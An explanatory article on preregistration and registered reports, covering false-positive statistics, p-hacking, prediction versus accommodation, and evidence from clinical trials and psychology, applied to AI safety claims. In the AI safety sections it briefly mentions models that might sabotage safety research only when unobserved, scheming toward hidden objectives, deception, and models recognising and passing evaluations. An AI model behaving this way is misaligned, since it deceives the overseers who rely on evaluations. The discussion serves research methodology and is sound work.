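# Preregistration and registered reports for AI safety research

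## What are preregistration and registered reports, and what problem do they address?

Preregistration is the practice of recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a dated document that nobody can alter later, before anyone knows the results. A registered report is a journal article for which peer reviewers assess the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish the study, before any results exist. Medicine was the first field to adopt registration on a large scale, for clinical trials. Psychologists took it up after 2011, when many had stopped trusting their field's findings. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, have their own reason to be interested, because it may be years before anyone can decisively test a claim about future models. Both practices address a statistical problem.

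### Significance tests and false positives

Suppose researchers give a drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another, and the first group recovers a little faster. Some difference would turn up even if the drug did nothing, because no two groups of people are alike. Researchers use a significance test to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as these if the null hypothesis (here, that the drug has no effect) were true. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05 and treat it as a positive finding.

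A significance test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when there is no effect. With a threshold of 0.05, a single properly conducted test of a true null hypothesis produces a false positive 5% of the time. A false negative is a failure to detect a real effect. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, so a study with 80% power misses an effect of that size one time in five. Larger samples give more power, and smaller effects need larger samples to detect.

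That 5% chance of a false positive applies to a single test. If researchers run twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, each has a 95% chance of correctly coming out negative. The chance that all twenty do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Running twenty tests is fine if the researchers report all of them, because readers can then demand a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by twenty (the Bonferroni correction) brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. Readers who see only the one significant result cannot make this correction. For that reason, *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) argues that a p-value is informative only to someone who knows how many tests were run.

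### Flexible analysis

Selective reporting can also happen inside a single experiment without anyone feeling dishonest, because every analysis involves choices, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measure to treat as the main one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found several rules for excluding implausibly fast reaction times. Some articles dropped anything under 100 milliseconds, others anything under 150, 200 or 300, and others the fastest 2.5%. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher who tries several and keeps the one that gives the result they wanted can defend that one too. AI experiments involve similar choices, such as the prompts, the model version and the scoring rule.

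The three psychologists generated 15,000 random samples for each of several scenarios, with no real effect in the data. They then counted how often a researcher with some freedom would find at least one result at p < 0.05. The basic design compared two groups of 20.

| What the simulated researcher could do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Run one planned test | 5% (nominal) |
| (a) Measure two correlated outcomes; test each, and their average | 9.5% |
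| (b) Test; if the result is not significant, add 10 observations per group and test again | 7.7% |
| (c) Test with and without gender in the analysis | 11.7% |
| (d) Run three conditions; report any two of them, or all three | 12.6% |
| (a) and (b) | 14.4% |
| (a), (b) and (c) | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Together, the four freedoms make a false positive more likely than a correct negative, though none looks alarming alone. Even at a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, a researcher with all four gets a false positive 21.5% of the time. Frequent peeking at the data is a problem even without the other freedoms. Someone who starts with 10 observations per group and tests again after every addition, stopping at the first significant result or at 50 per group, will get a false positive 22% of the time.

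Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment. They reported that 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). The numbers were all genuine, but in a fuller account printed alongside, they disclosed that the study had 34 participants, a third song, and about a dozen questionnaire items, and that they had checked the results after roughly every ten people. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of the participants' fathers; without the adjustment, p was 0.33.

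Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn later called this behaviour p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant, then reporting that one. Looking back in 2018, they recalled that they and many colleagues had freely admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance, and had thought of it as something like jaywalking.

Unlike p-hacking, which varies the analysis while the hypothesis stays fixed, HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") means presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved was the relevant one. If the treatment is useless and the outcomes are independent, at least one will still come out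 significant 23% of the time. The reasoning is circular because the researcher uses the same data to form the hypothesis and to test it. Researchers can do this in good faith, since hindsight bias leads people to believe sincerely that they would have predicted, or did predict, what they have just seen.

Even a researcher who runs only one test may have an inflated false-positive rate, because they might have excluded other participants or chosen another measure if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. The Bonferroni correction can't fix it, because the correction depends on the number of tests, and nobody can count the tests a researcher would have run on different data.

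Many discoveries start with exploratory analysis, which searches data for hypotheses. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed before seeing the data, and a p-value has its textbook meaning only in this kind of analysis. Exploratory analysis is useful, but it does harm when researchers present it as confirmatory.

### What a positive result is worth

The chance that a positive finding is true depends on the study's power and the hypothesis's prior plausibility as well as the p-value, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean a 96% chance that the finding is true. If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses once each, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and 200 of the hypotheses are true (a prior probability of 20%), they can expect to detect 160 of the true effects and get 40 false positives from the 800 false hypotheses. Of these 200 positive findings, 80% are true.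 The other 20% is the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive findings that are false.

Suppose flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 50%, somewhat below what the four freedoms produced in the simulation. The 800 false hypotheses then yield 400 positive findings, and only 160 of the 560 total positive findings are true, about 29%. Flexible analysis would presumably also detect some of the 40 true effects that the planned tests missed, but even if it detected all of them, only 200 of 600 positive findings, or a third, would be true.

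The general formula comes from the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses in a field, α the false-positive rate and 1 − β the power, the probability that a positive finding is true is

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

In the example R is 200/800, or 0.25, and the formula gives 0.20/0.25, which is again 80%. Ioannidis also roughly estimated how often positive results are true in different kinds of research, taking bias into account. For a good, adequately powered randomised trial of a treatment with even odds of working, the figure is about 85%. For exploratory epidemiology with one true relationship for every ten false ones, it is about 20%, even with good power. He also expected fields with settled methods of analysis to do better than fields where the methods are still experimental and researchers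 report only their best results, and he gave artificial intelligence as an example of the second kind.

Journals also mislead readers through publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and leave negative ones unpublished, even when every researcher is scrupulous and nobody p-hacks. Suppose ten teams each run one planned test of the same 1,000 hypotheses, 200 of which are true, and only positive results are published. Practically all of the 200 true effects will get at least one positive report, but so will 40% of the 800 false ones (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 321. A reader who knows only that some team found an effect should put the chance that it is real at 200 in 521, or 38%.

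### How a preregistration works

To preregister a study, the researcher first writes a plan. AsPredicted, a site that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn launched in 2015, reduces the plan to eight questions, which cover whether any data exist already; the main question or hypothesis; the key outcome and how the researchers will measure it; the conditions; the exact analyses they will run; how they will treat outliers and exclusions; the number of observations, or the rule for deciding it; and anything else they want to record. A prediction is optional. Simmons and colleagues regard the analysis plan as the part that matters, and consider it perfectly acceptable to pose a question and say how one intends to answer it.

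Next the researcher deposits the plan with a registry that fixes its date and wording. AsPredicted produces a time-stamped page with a link for checking that it is authentic. On OSF, a widely used platform of the non-profit Center for Open Science, a registration is a frozen copy that the researcher can never edit or delete, according to the site's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*. Withdrawing it leaves a public stub of basic information. Ordinary OSF registrations get no outside review, so the date certifies when the researchers made the plan and says nothing about its quality. (The Center stopped accepting new general-purpose OSF projects in November 2026, but the Center for Open Science's *OSF Project Changes* lists registrations among the services that continue unchanged.)

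Researchers who fear that rivals will take their idea can keep their plan private. OSF allows an embargo of up to four years, while an AsPredicted plan stays private until its authors release it. This difference matters for publication bias, because a registry helps outsiders find unpublished studies only if the plans eventually become public.

The study itself rarely goes exactly to plan. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who registers an experiment on 100 infants but can recruit only 60, and some of them fall asleep, which her exclusion rules do not cover. If she records the changes before seeing any outcomes, the test is as good as before. If she has already seen the outcomes, the changes risk introducing bias, but readers can still compare what she did with what she had planned. Nosek, Beck and colleagues, in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, advise reporting the results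 under both the original and the changed plan, with a table that explains every deviation. OSF's guide *Preregistration* also recommends that the final article link to the plan, report every planned test and label every unplanned one.

### How a registered report works

Peer review of a registered report starts while the study can still be changed. In stage 1, the authors submit an introduction, hypotheses, methods, an analysis plan and any pilot data. Reviewers ask whether the question matters, whether the hypotheses follow from the theory, and whether the methods are sound and detailed enough for others to repeat. They also look for checks that will show whether the experiment worked, whatever the main result, such as a positive control (a test of an effect already known to exist). *Reviewer and Author Guidelines*, a template that journals can adopt, requires at least 90% power for each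 standard significance test. This halves the chance of missing a real effect compared with the usual 80% power, which matters a good deal when a journal is about to commit to publishing null results.

If the plan passes, often after revision, the journal grants in-principle acceptance. This commits it to publishing the article whether or not the results support the hypotheses, as long as the authors follow the plan, the quality checks succeed and the conclusions fit the evidence. The authors normally register the approved plan in a repository before carrying out the study. Under the template, they must consult the editors about any change before data collection ends, and must return to stage 1 if the change is substantial. Authors who withdraw agree to let the journal publish a short summary of the abandoned study.

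In stage 2, the authors add the results and discussion, and reviewers check the article against the approved plan. The authors may include exploratory analyses under a separate heading. Reviewers may not reopen the debate about the hypotheses or methods, and editors may not reject the article because of its results or new doubts about the design (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*). The main drawback is that stage 1 review typically delays the start of the research by several months.

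Preregistration and in-principle acceptance therefore address different problems. A public plan exposes flexible analysis because anyone can compare it with the article. In the worked example, a researcher who keeps to the plan brings the false-positive rate back from 50% towards 5%. But the journal can still reject the finished article for being negative, and the registry can then only provide a record of the missing study. Only a decision made without seeing the results prevents the journal from favoring positive ones. In results-blind review, a variant that Chambers and Tzavella describe, the journal makes this decision after the study is finished. This addresses the journal's bias but does not prevent p-hacking. Neither preregistration nor in-principle acceptance changes the 20% prior, so a field that tests mostly implausible hypotheses will still produce many false positives, however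 carefully it registers them.

### Origins

The philosopher Charles Peirce argued in 1878 that a scientist should state a hypothesis before making the observations that test it. Medicine later made this a rule for clinical trials. A 1997 United States law required the registration of certain trials, the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had made registration a condition of publication. Psychologists took up the idea around 2011, the year of the simulation paper, a major fraud case, and an article in a leading journal that reported evidence of people sensing future events. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal had proposed judging studies on their procedures alone in 1966, and a small parapsychology journal had used a format close to registered reports from 1976 to 1992, largely unnoticed. The modern format began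 in 2013 at the journals *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. More than 300 journals have now used it, according to the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page. In June 2026 *Nature*, which had limited the format to cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences, opened it to every discipline it covers, including engineering, according to its publisher's announcement, *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026).

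## Why should a dated prediction count for more when a safety claim takes years to test?

The results of a psychology experiment usually arrive soon after the plan and bear directly on the hypothesis. Safety claims vary widely in how soon and how directly researchers can test them. Some are about a model that can be tested today, some about the next generation of models, and some about systems far more capable than any now available.

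### Three kinds of safety claim

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) made a claim about a model they could already test. They placed a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated scenarios as a research assistant at an AI lab and reported initial evidence that it did not tend to sabotage safety research. They tested few scenarios, and the model could tell the tests from real use when asked to. A model might also sabotage research only when confident it would not be caught. But anyone who doubts the result and has access to the model can write new scenarios and run them next week.

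Claims about the next generation of models take longer to check. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict whether a set of training data would make a model more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other way. They fitted their forecaster to 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones. Given one case where the problem appeared and one where it did not, the forecaster ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These forecasts could be checked at once because all the models already existed. Anyone who applies the method to a model that nobody has trained yet will have to wait. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) leaves a similar question open, because it does not test whether its improvements to current models survive extensive further training on other tasks.

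A decisive test of a far more capable system may be too dangerous to run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to produce the evidence that the next is not pursuing a hidden objective (scheming). Researchers can't put a very powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how far the results carry over. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) notes that nobody can ethically "test to failure" when failure might harm a whole civilisation, and proposes treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests.

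The date of a hypothesis about today's model matters little, because researchers can run a new test if they doubt the old one. A prediction about the next generation of models can't be retested this way, because that generation arrives only once and everyone then knows how it behaves. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether the date should matter even in that case.

### Prediction and accommodation

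Lipton (1998), in *The Philosophy of Science*, defines a successful prediction as a case where the scientist has the theory first and the data later agree with it. In accommodation, the data come first and the scientist builds the theory to fit them. William Whewell held in the 1840s that predictions carry special weight because a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

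John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1921, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, and that the extra support comes from this reason, so a lucky guess gains nothing from being made early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a later counterexample from Colin Howson. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the draws. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was based on them.

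A popular argument for giving predictions more weight compares two archers. One hits a bull's-eye already painted on a barn, while the other shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the arrow. Lipton thought prediction did have an advantage, but he rejected this argument because it confuses the theory with the theorist. Different data would have contradicted the theory whether it was proposed before or after the data were collected, so the order affects only the scientist's risk of embarrassment.

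Lipton's own argument was that a scientist who already has the data may fudge, perhaps unconsciously, by adding complications to a theory so that it fits more of the data. Someone who doesn't yet know the result can't do this, because they can't tell which complication to add. Lipton compared this to a double-blind drug trial, where the doctor judges patients more reliably because they don't know who received the drug. Readers could ignore the date if they could recognise a fudge directly, but scientists are imperfect judges of this, especially in their own work.

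In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person sees the apparently random results of 99 coin flips and then predicts heads for the 100th. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the results alternate between tails and heads. The advantage of prediction then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern and we learn nothing more from the date of the prediction.

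John Worrall also thinks accommodated evidence is often weaker, but in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he denies that the order in time matters. In his account, evidence is weaker when the theory needed it to set a free parameter. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist who calculates the wavelength from an interference pattern can't count that pattern as evidence for the wave theory, but can count a correct prediction for a different experiment. A claim that deception appears "once models are capable enough" also has a free parameter, the capability threshold. If its author raises the threshold each time a model turns out to be honest, none of those results supports the claim.

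In Deborah Mayo's account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. A hypothesis fitted to data can meet this standard. For example, if a teacher calculates a class's average score from the list of scores, the resulting hypothesis about the average could hardly be false if it fits the list. Fitting can also fall far short of the standard, as when researchers compare many infant experiences with many later traits and build a hypothesis on the strongest correlation.

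These positions are closer than they look. Few philosophers now deny that a successful prediction can be a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a theory that wasn't adjusted to fit the data. Readers would have little need for the prediction's date if they knew exactly how the hypothesis came about, including every version its author discarded, but readers of research rarely know this.

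Rubin (2024) objects in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* that the value of dating a prediction depends on how one defines severity. Karl Popper measured it as p(e, hb)/p(e, b), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given background knowledge alone. This formula doesn't include the researcher's conduct, so a registered plan can't help anyone calculate it. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) adds that a preregistered hypothesis may receive a weaker test than one formed afterwards, and that openness at the time of publication is enough to judge severity. The first point is right, but the second is more doubtful when the test is late, because a researcher can publish all the data and code in 2030 and still leave out four versions of the claim that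 failed in the meantime.

### Vague and sharp predictions

A date is worth little if the prediction was bound to come true. The likelihood ratio measures how much a result E supports a hypothesis H:

P(E|H) / P(E|not H).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds.

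Suppose a theory about how a training method affects deception is used to predict the next model's deception rate on a test, and every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely if the theory is false. The prediction "above 20%" would then have an 80% chance of success even if the theory were false, so success multiplies the odds that the theory is true by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. The prediction "between 30% and 40%" would have only a 10% chance of success if the theory were false, so success can multiply those odds by up to 10.

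| Share of outcomes that fit the prediction | Largest possible factor | Highest probability after success, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 1% | 100 | 96% |

These are upper limits. If the 30–40% band has only a 60% chance under the theory, and a 10% chance if the theory is false, success multiplies the odds by 6 and failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Even a narrow band can be easy to hit. If the current model scores 35% and everyone expects little change, the result might have a 70% chance of landing in the band even if the theory is false, and success can then multiply the odds by at most about 1.4. For this reason Popper wanted tests in which the new theory and an accepted rival predict different results.

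One bet shows how slowly such evidence accumulates. In late 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano wrote, lists his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, and its absence would favour Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI announced a gold-level score under the contestants' exam rules in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. After more than three years, the result favoured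 Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 2 at most. Some readers had thought even that was too much, since neither man had studied the question closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

### What delay adds

Years of waiting give people more opportunities to misremember or reinterpret a claim. *Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes a classic study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth in which participants estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their estimates afterwards. Some who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely remembered having thought it likely. This effect of hindsight bias on memory depends, among other things, on how much time has passed, according to *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*. Experts are also prone to it. In *Expert Political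 judgment*, his notes on Philip Tetlock's book of the same name, Collins records that many of Tetlock's forecasters claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

Communities also forget selectively. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports an impression that newcomers to the effective altruism community knew about Yudkowsky's contributions but often not about the weaker parts of his record. That is one person's impression, but selective forgetting is plausible because people have more reason to repeat a prediction that came true.

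Definitions also change over time. Bowkis and colleagues count a model as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, while other researchers reserve the word for a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A 2026 prediction that "the next generation will not scheme" could be false under the broader definition and true under the narrower one. By the time the result is known, the predictor's reputation may depend on which definition is used. Christiano and Yudkowsky settled some of their terms in advance. An existing version of the Olympiad challenge required the AI to be open source, and Yudkowsky made clear that his probability was for the technical capability alone. Even so, when the gold-level result arrived, one commenter doubted at first that it met the terms, and another had lost track of the views of AI behind the disagreement. A useful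 record therefore has to state both the prediction and why it follows from the hypothesis.

Popper did not worry much about biased scientists because he expected their rivals, or the next generation, to refute them. But they can only do so if the claim stays fixed.

### Why the whole list matters

One correct dated prediction can still mislead. Suppose a forecaster with a good theory has a 50% chance of getting each difficult prediction right, while a forecaster who is guessing has a 10% chance. If someone announces a single prediction and it comes true, the odds that they have a good theory rise by a factor of 5.

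Suppose a guesser and a good forecaster each registered 20 independent predictions privately and published one that succeeded. A guesser with a 10% chance on each prediction has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the good forecaster is almost certain to have one. The reader learns only that at least one prediction succeeded, which favors the good forecaster by a factor of just 1.14, even though the time stamp is genuine.

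The full list is far more informative. Ten successes out of 20 would multiply the odds of a good theory by about 27,000, and two would divide them by almost 1,600. The odds would rise with six or more successes and fall with five or fewer. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* therefore recommends enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking, advance registration, numerical probabilities, and terms clear enough for people to agree on what happened.

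The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent, which is often false in safety research. Bowkis and colleagues warn that pieces of evidence about a system tend to share assumptions and methods, so people who combine them may become overconfident. If 20 predictions about one model all succeed or fail together, they provide no more evidence than a single prediction.

### What a dated record cannot do

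Recording a prediction today does not make the decisive test happen sooner. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the first clear evidence against an optimistic safety assessment could come after developers have deployed a misaligned system. The record would then show who had been wrong, but possibly too late for anyone to use the information.

A dated prediction also cannot make an available test representative of the situation people care about. Suppose a safe model passes an evaluation 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that recognises evaluations passes 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, whether or not anyone predicted it. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between their own measures. When they removed suspect examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions about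 misbehaviour but showed little improvement in an audit of open-ended conversations.

Shorter-term predictions can provide some evidence of a forecaster's judgement before a long-term claim can be tested. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* discusses whether success on three-year questions is evidence of good judgement on thirty-year ones. Its author expects people who forecast well over three years to have a better chance of doing so over thirty than people who were unreliable over three, but concedes that they may turn out to be no better than random guessing. For AI safety, this favours registering predictions about each new generation of models, even when the most important claim concerns a much later one. The inference from earlier models to later ones weakens as the gap in capability grows, and a long list of successes on modest systems could encourage too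 much confidence about a system that behaves differently.

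## Did preregistration reduce false positives in medicine and psychology?

Leading medical journals have required registration of clinical trials since 2005, and psychologists have preregistered studies in large numbers for about a decade. Researchers have compared registered with unregistered studies, mainly on how often the results are positive, how large the reported effects are, and whether p-values bunch just below 0.05. These measures are indirect, because counting false positives would require knowing which hypotheses are true.

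The share of positive results is the most popular of these measures, and it is easy to misread. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, α the false-positive rate and 1 − β the power, the expected share of positive results is

(1 − β)π + α(1 − π).

P-hacking increases the share of positive results that are false by raising the false-positive rate, but that share also depends on how likely the hypotheses are to be true. Suppose cautious researchers test hypotheses of which half are true, bold researchers test hypotheses of which a fifth are true, and both groups have 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The cautious researchers will get positive results 47.5% of the time, and 5% of those results will be false. The bold researchers will get positive results 22% of the time, but 18% of those will be false. A drop in positive results is therefore weak evidence of a drop in false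 ones unless the hypotheses being compared were about equally likely to be true.

### How registration became compulsory in medicine

The 1997 American law that led to ClinicalTrials.gov covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors then extended registration to clinical trials in general by threatening to refuse publication. According to Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, researchers who started recruiting patients on or after 1 July 2005 had to register the trial before enrolling anyone, and those with trials already under way had until 13 September 2005.

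A second American law followed in 2007. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) describes it as slightly looser than the journals' rule, because sponsors can register up to 21 days after a trial starts. The law also requires sponsors to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Fines can exceed $10,000 a day, but regulators did not send the first notice of non-compliance until April 2021. Two years later they had sent four and fined nobody.

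Many researchers did not follow the registration rules. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a systematic review, estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Of 133 trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample that began after the journals' rule took effect, researchers registered 69 on time and 22 not at all. Even when sponsors register on time, ClinicalTrials.gov requires only brief details, including the design, main outcome measures and timetable, and not a full analysis plan. Sponsors can also edit the entry at any time, though the old versions remain public.

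### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that registration changed medical results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

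Kaplan and Irvin chose trials this large because researchers publish nearly all of them whatever the result, which makes publication bias an unlikely explanation. They also checked whether the later trials more often compared treatments with something stronger than a placebo, but about the same share used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Their most direct evidence that registration made the difference is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the researchers running those trials had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

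But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Statistical adjustment doesn't help, because all the registered trials came after the unregistered ones. Usual care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The Institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals had also adopted stricter reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

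Their list of trials gives further reason for doubt. Registration alone could explain the whole fall only if about six in seven of the early successes were spurious, which is hard to believe when they include a trial of beta-blockers after heart attacks and one of treatment for high blood pressure in older people. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and two of those had been published by the end of that year. The investigators in these 18 trials had presumably settled the designs, and quite possibly the main outcomes, before the registry existed.

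Another possible explanation, that the trials changed what they measured, is weak. More than half of the early trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, which are easier to change than death rates, while only four of the later ones did. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the success rate fell just as steeply, from about half to 1 in 21.

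### Registered and unregistered trials from the same years

Comparing trials from the same period removes the effect of time and shows a much smaller difference. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined all 1,122 eligible randomised trials published in December 2012. The main result was positive in 60.9% of the unregistered trials and 52.1% of the registered ones. After adjustment for sample size, funding and several design features, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive (risk ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).

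Even this small gap may not be entirely due to researchers committing to their outcomes in advance. Odutayo and colleagues separated trials registered by about the start of the study from those registered later, and the risk ratios were almost identical (0.87 and 0.88). If committing in advance explained the gap, late registration should have made less difference, since some of those researchers could already have seen results. The registered trials were also larger, with a median of 105 participants against 66, and more of them took place at several hospitals. The way positive results were counted may also have contributed to the gap. When an article named no main outcome, which was more common for unregistered trials, Odutayo and colleagues used the one its authors emphasised, and authors tend to emphasise successes.

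Dechartres and colleagues made a tighter comparison by looking within meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials of the same treatment), so that registered and unregistered trials addressed much the same question. In 32 meta-analyses with 165 trials, they compared the odds ratios for a bad outcome in trials registered on time with those in all other trials. The odds ratios in the other trials were typically 0.81 times those in the timely trials. If a treatment's odds ratio was 0.80 in the timely trials, it would typically be about 0.65 in the others, a noticeably larger benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes 1, meaning no difference.

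Studies of single specialties mostly lean the same way without being conclusive:

- In *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*, 67% of the trials with timely registration were positive, against 73% of the rest (p = 0.105).
- In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, which covers acupuncture, the figures were 53% for registered and 56% for unregistered trials. Trials with timely registration actually had a slightly higher share of significant results than all the others.
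- For new cancer drugs, Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, found no difference in how often registered and unregistered trials favoured the drug.

Decker and Ottaviani also cite Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015), who found no evidence that the journals' registration requirements affected publication bias. If registration had reduced positive results across medicine by anything close to the amount in the heart trials, studies of this kind should have easily detected it.

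### The p-values of registered drug trials

Counting positive results is an imprecise way to detect p-hacking, because most positive results in a good trial may be real. Decker and Ottaviani instead examined 10,120 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,810 drug trials in ClinicalTrials.gov. They converted each to a z-score, a scale on which p = 0.05 corresponds to 1.96. If researchers report everything they find, z-scores just above 1.96 should be about as common as those just below. A jump at 1.96 suggests that some researchers adjusted their results to reach significance or left out those that fell short.

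Among the 1,206 trials that sponsors registered after the start date, the estimated density of results was 54% higher just above the threshold than just below it. The 3,604 trials registered on time showed no significant jump. Secondary outcomes, which matter much less for a drug's approval, showed no jump in either group. The jump among late registrations came mainly from trials where the delay exceeded 10% of the trial's duration, as one would expect if a long delay gives researchers more chance to see how the trial is going.

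Trials registered on time also tend to follow other good practices, such as blinding and independent data monitoring. Decker and Ottaviani therefore repeated the comparison, first adjusting for these practices and then comparing trials by the same sponsor, and the difference remained. This is better evidence than the heart trials offer because it compares trials run by the same company. A company might still register its more carefully run trials earlier, and Decker and Ottaviani don't claim to have proved causation.

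Their sample is also unusual. Only 9.5% of the eligible trials in the registry had reported an exact p-value, and these tended to be larger and better designed. Trials that were never registered are missing. The test can also detect only small shifts in p-values around 0.05, so it would miss a researcher who drops a failed main outcome in favour of one with p = 0.001.

Some patterns that look like p-hacking have other causes. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, found more statistically significant results in phase III drug trials than in the smaller phase II trials that precede them. Companies tend to drop drugs that do badly in phase II, and for large companies this selection explained almost all of the excess. For small companies, part of the excess remained unexplained, and there was also a jump in results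 at the 5% significance threshold.

### Psychology

Psychologists mostly preregister by choice, and some use registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

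The formula at the start of this section shows why a 96% rate of positive results is suspicious. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, unbiased studies with 80% power would give positive results only 80% of the time, and many psychology studies have had less power than that. The 44% rate for registered reports is much easier to explain. If registered reports have 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 46% of their hypotheses are true and about 6% of their positive findings are false.

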